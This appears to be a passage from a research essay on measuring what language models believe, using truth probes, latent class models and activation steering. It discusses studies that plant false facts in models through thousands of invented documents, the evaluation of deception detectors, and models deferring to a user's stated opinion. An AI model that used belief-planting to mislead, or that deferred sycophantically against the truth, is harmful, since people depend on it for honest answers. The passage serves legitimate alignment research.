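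Deeper training made the distinction less clear. One method trained the model on a written account of the character's worldview, then on the character's reflections about itself. This raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of the claims. A direction that separates claims the character would accept from claims it would reject was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. A table that includes readings along both directions should therefore show two dimensions.

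This is good evidence that a truth probe doesn't simply track the character's opinion. But people supplied the labels for that probe, so the result doesn't show that an unsupervised model would learn the same direction.

### Planted beliefs as a test

A researcher can test the procedure on beliefs planted by training, because their content is known. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one method, they stated the fact in a persuasive prompt. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

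Prompting and training on documents both changed what the model did in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. After either one, ordinary truth probes usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. Slocum and colleagues then challenged the claim by telling the model to answer from first principles or having another model argue against it. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it unless it was as implausible as a new law of gravity.

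This is almost a ready-made version of the worked example. If challenges replace the opposing user, a fact planted by documents should give the pattern yes, yes, yes, yes, while the same fact planted by a prompt should often give yes, yes, no, no. A truth probe applied without a challenge misses this difference, but a latent class model should find it. Nobody appears to have tried this. Twenty-four facts are too few rows to fit such a model, but each fact comes with a detailed story containing many separate claims, which could serve as rows instead. Claims from the same story would have to stay together when researchers split the data for testing.

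Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell planted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. A successful probe may have detected a trace of the training rather than disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary text. The experiment also doesn't provide known degrees of belief, though planting the same fact with different numbers of documents might at least give a known order from weaker to stronger belief.

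*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that checking whether training has planted a belief in a model requires the same methods as checking for any other belief, and that the model may still be playing a role rather than expressing a belief it holds. The researcher knows what the training data contained, but not necessarily what the model now believes.

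### Planted beliefs with more than two values

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, planted beliefs with a richer structure. The six beliefs about the self came from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. For each belief, they trained a separate version of each of ten language models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus.

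They then gave each version a questionnaire with 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. On topics absent from the training, such as coping and memory, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. A belief could also change unrelated behaviour. Across five sets of models, those trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to believe they were capable, on questions that both could answer correctly.

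Across the six beliefs, a single line from negative to positive explained 30% of the variation in how replies changed. Adding a term for the trained belief raised this to 40%. Adding another for its opposite raised it to 42%, because training on "incapable" also made "capable" replies more likely relative to other positive ones. An axis from incapable to capable can't represent this, because moving toward one end means moving away from the other.

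A researcher could fit a latent class model to the answers of these 60 trained versions, without using the labels, and check whether it recovers six classes. "Unlovable" would be the hardest class to recover, since training on it raised "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones. This would test whether the method can recover a belief with several values, but not whether it can recover beliefs about facts, because the beliefs trained here have no right answer to compare with.

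The main measurements are also probabilities of replies, not activations. Wu and colleagues found a direction in the activations of three models, and adding it to the untrained model produced at most 30% to 60% of the shift. But the planted beliefs depended little on the situation. When they subtracted each reply's score under a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for certain kinds of reply, which a latent class model would also detect and might mislabel as belief.

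### Changing the activations

An intervention can test what the context-dependent class means in a model without special training. *THESIS-MoE* constructs a direction for the user's stated belief by comparing activations with and without that statement, and then subtracts it from the activations. In the worked example, subtracting the direction in the opposed contexts should raise the rate of yes answers from 10% to 90% for context-dependent propositions and leave it at 50% for uninformed ones. If the rate rises for both, subtracting the direction probably makes the model say yes to anything. A random direction of the same size, like the one Sahin and colleagues used, shows how much any disturbance of that strength would change the answers.

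Success would show that the user's opinion causes the change, but not whether the model has deferred or changed its mind. To tell which, the researcher could use the indirect tasks of Slocum and colleagues. For example, after a user insists that cakes bake at 450°F, the researcher could ask the model to estimate how long a bakery's ovens will last. If the model reasons from the usual 350°F, it has probably only deferred. Persuasion is more likely if it reasons from 450°F, although a very deferential model might use the user's figure in every task.
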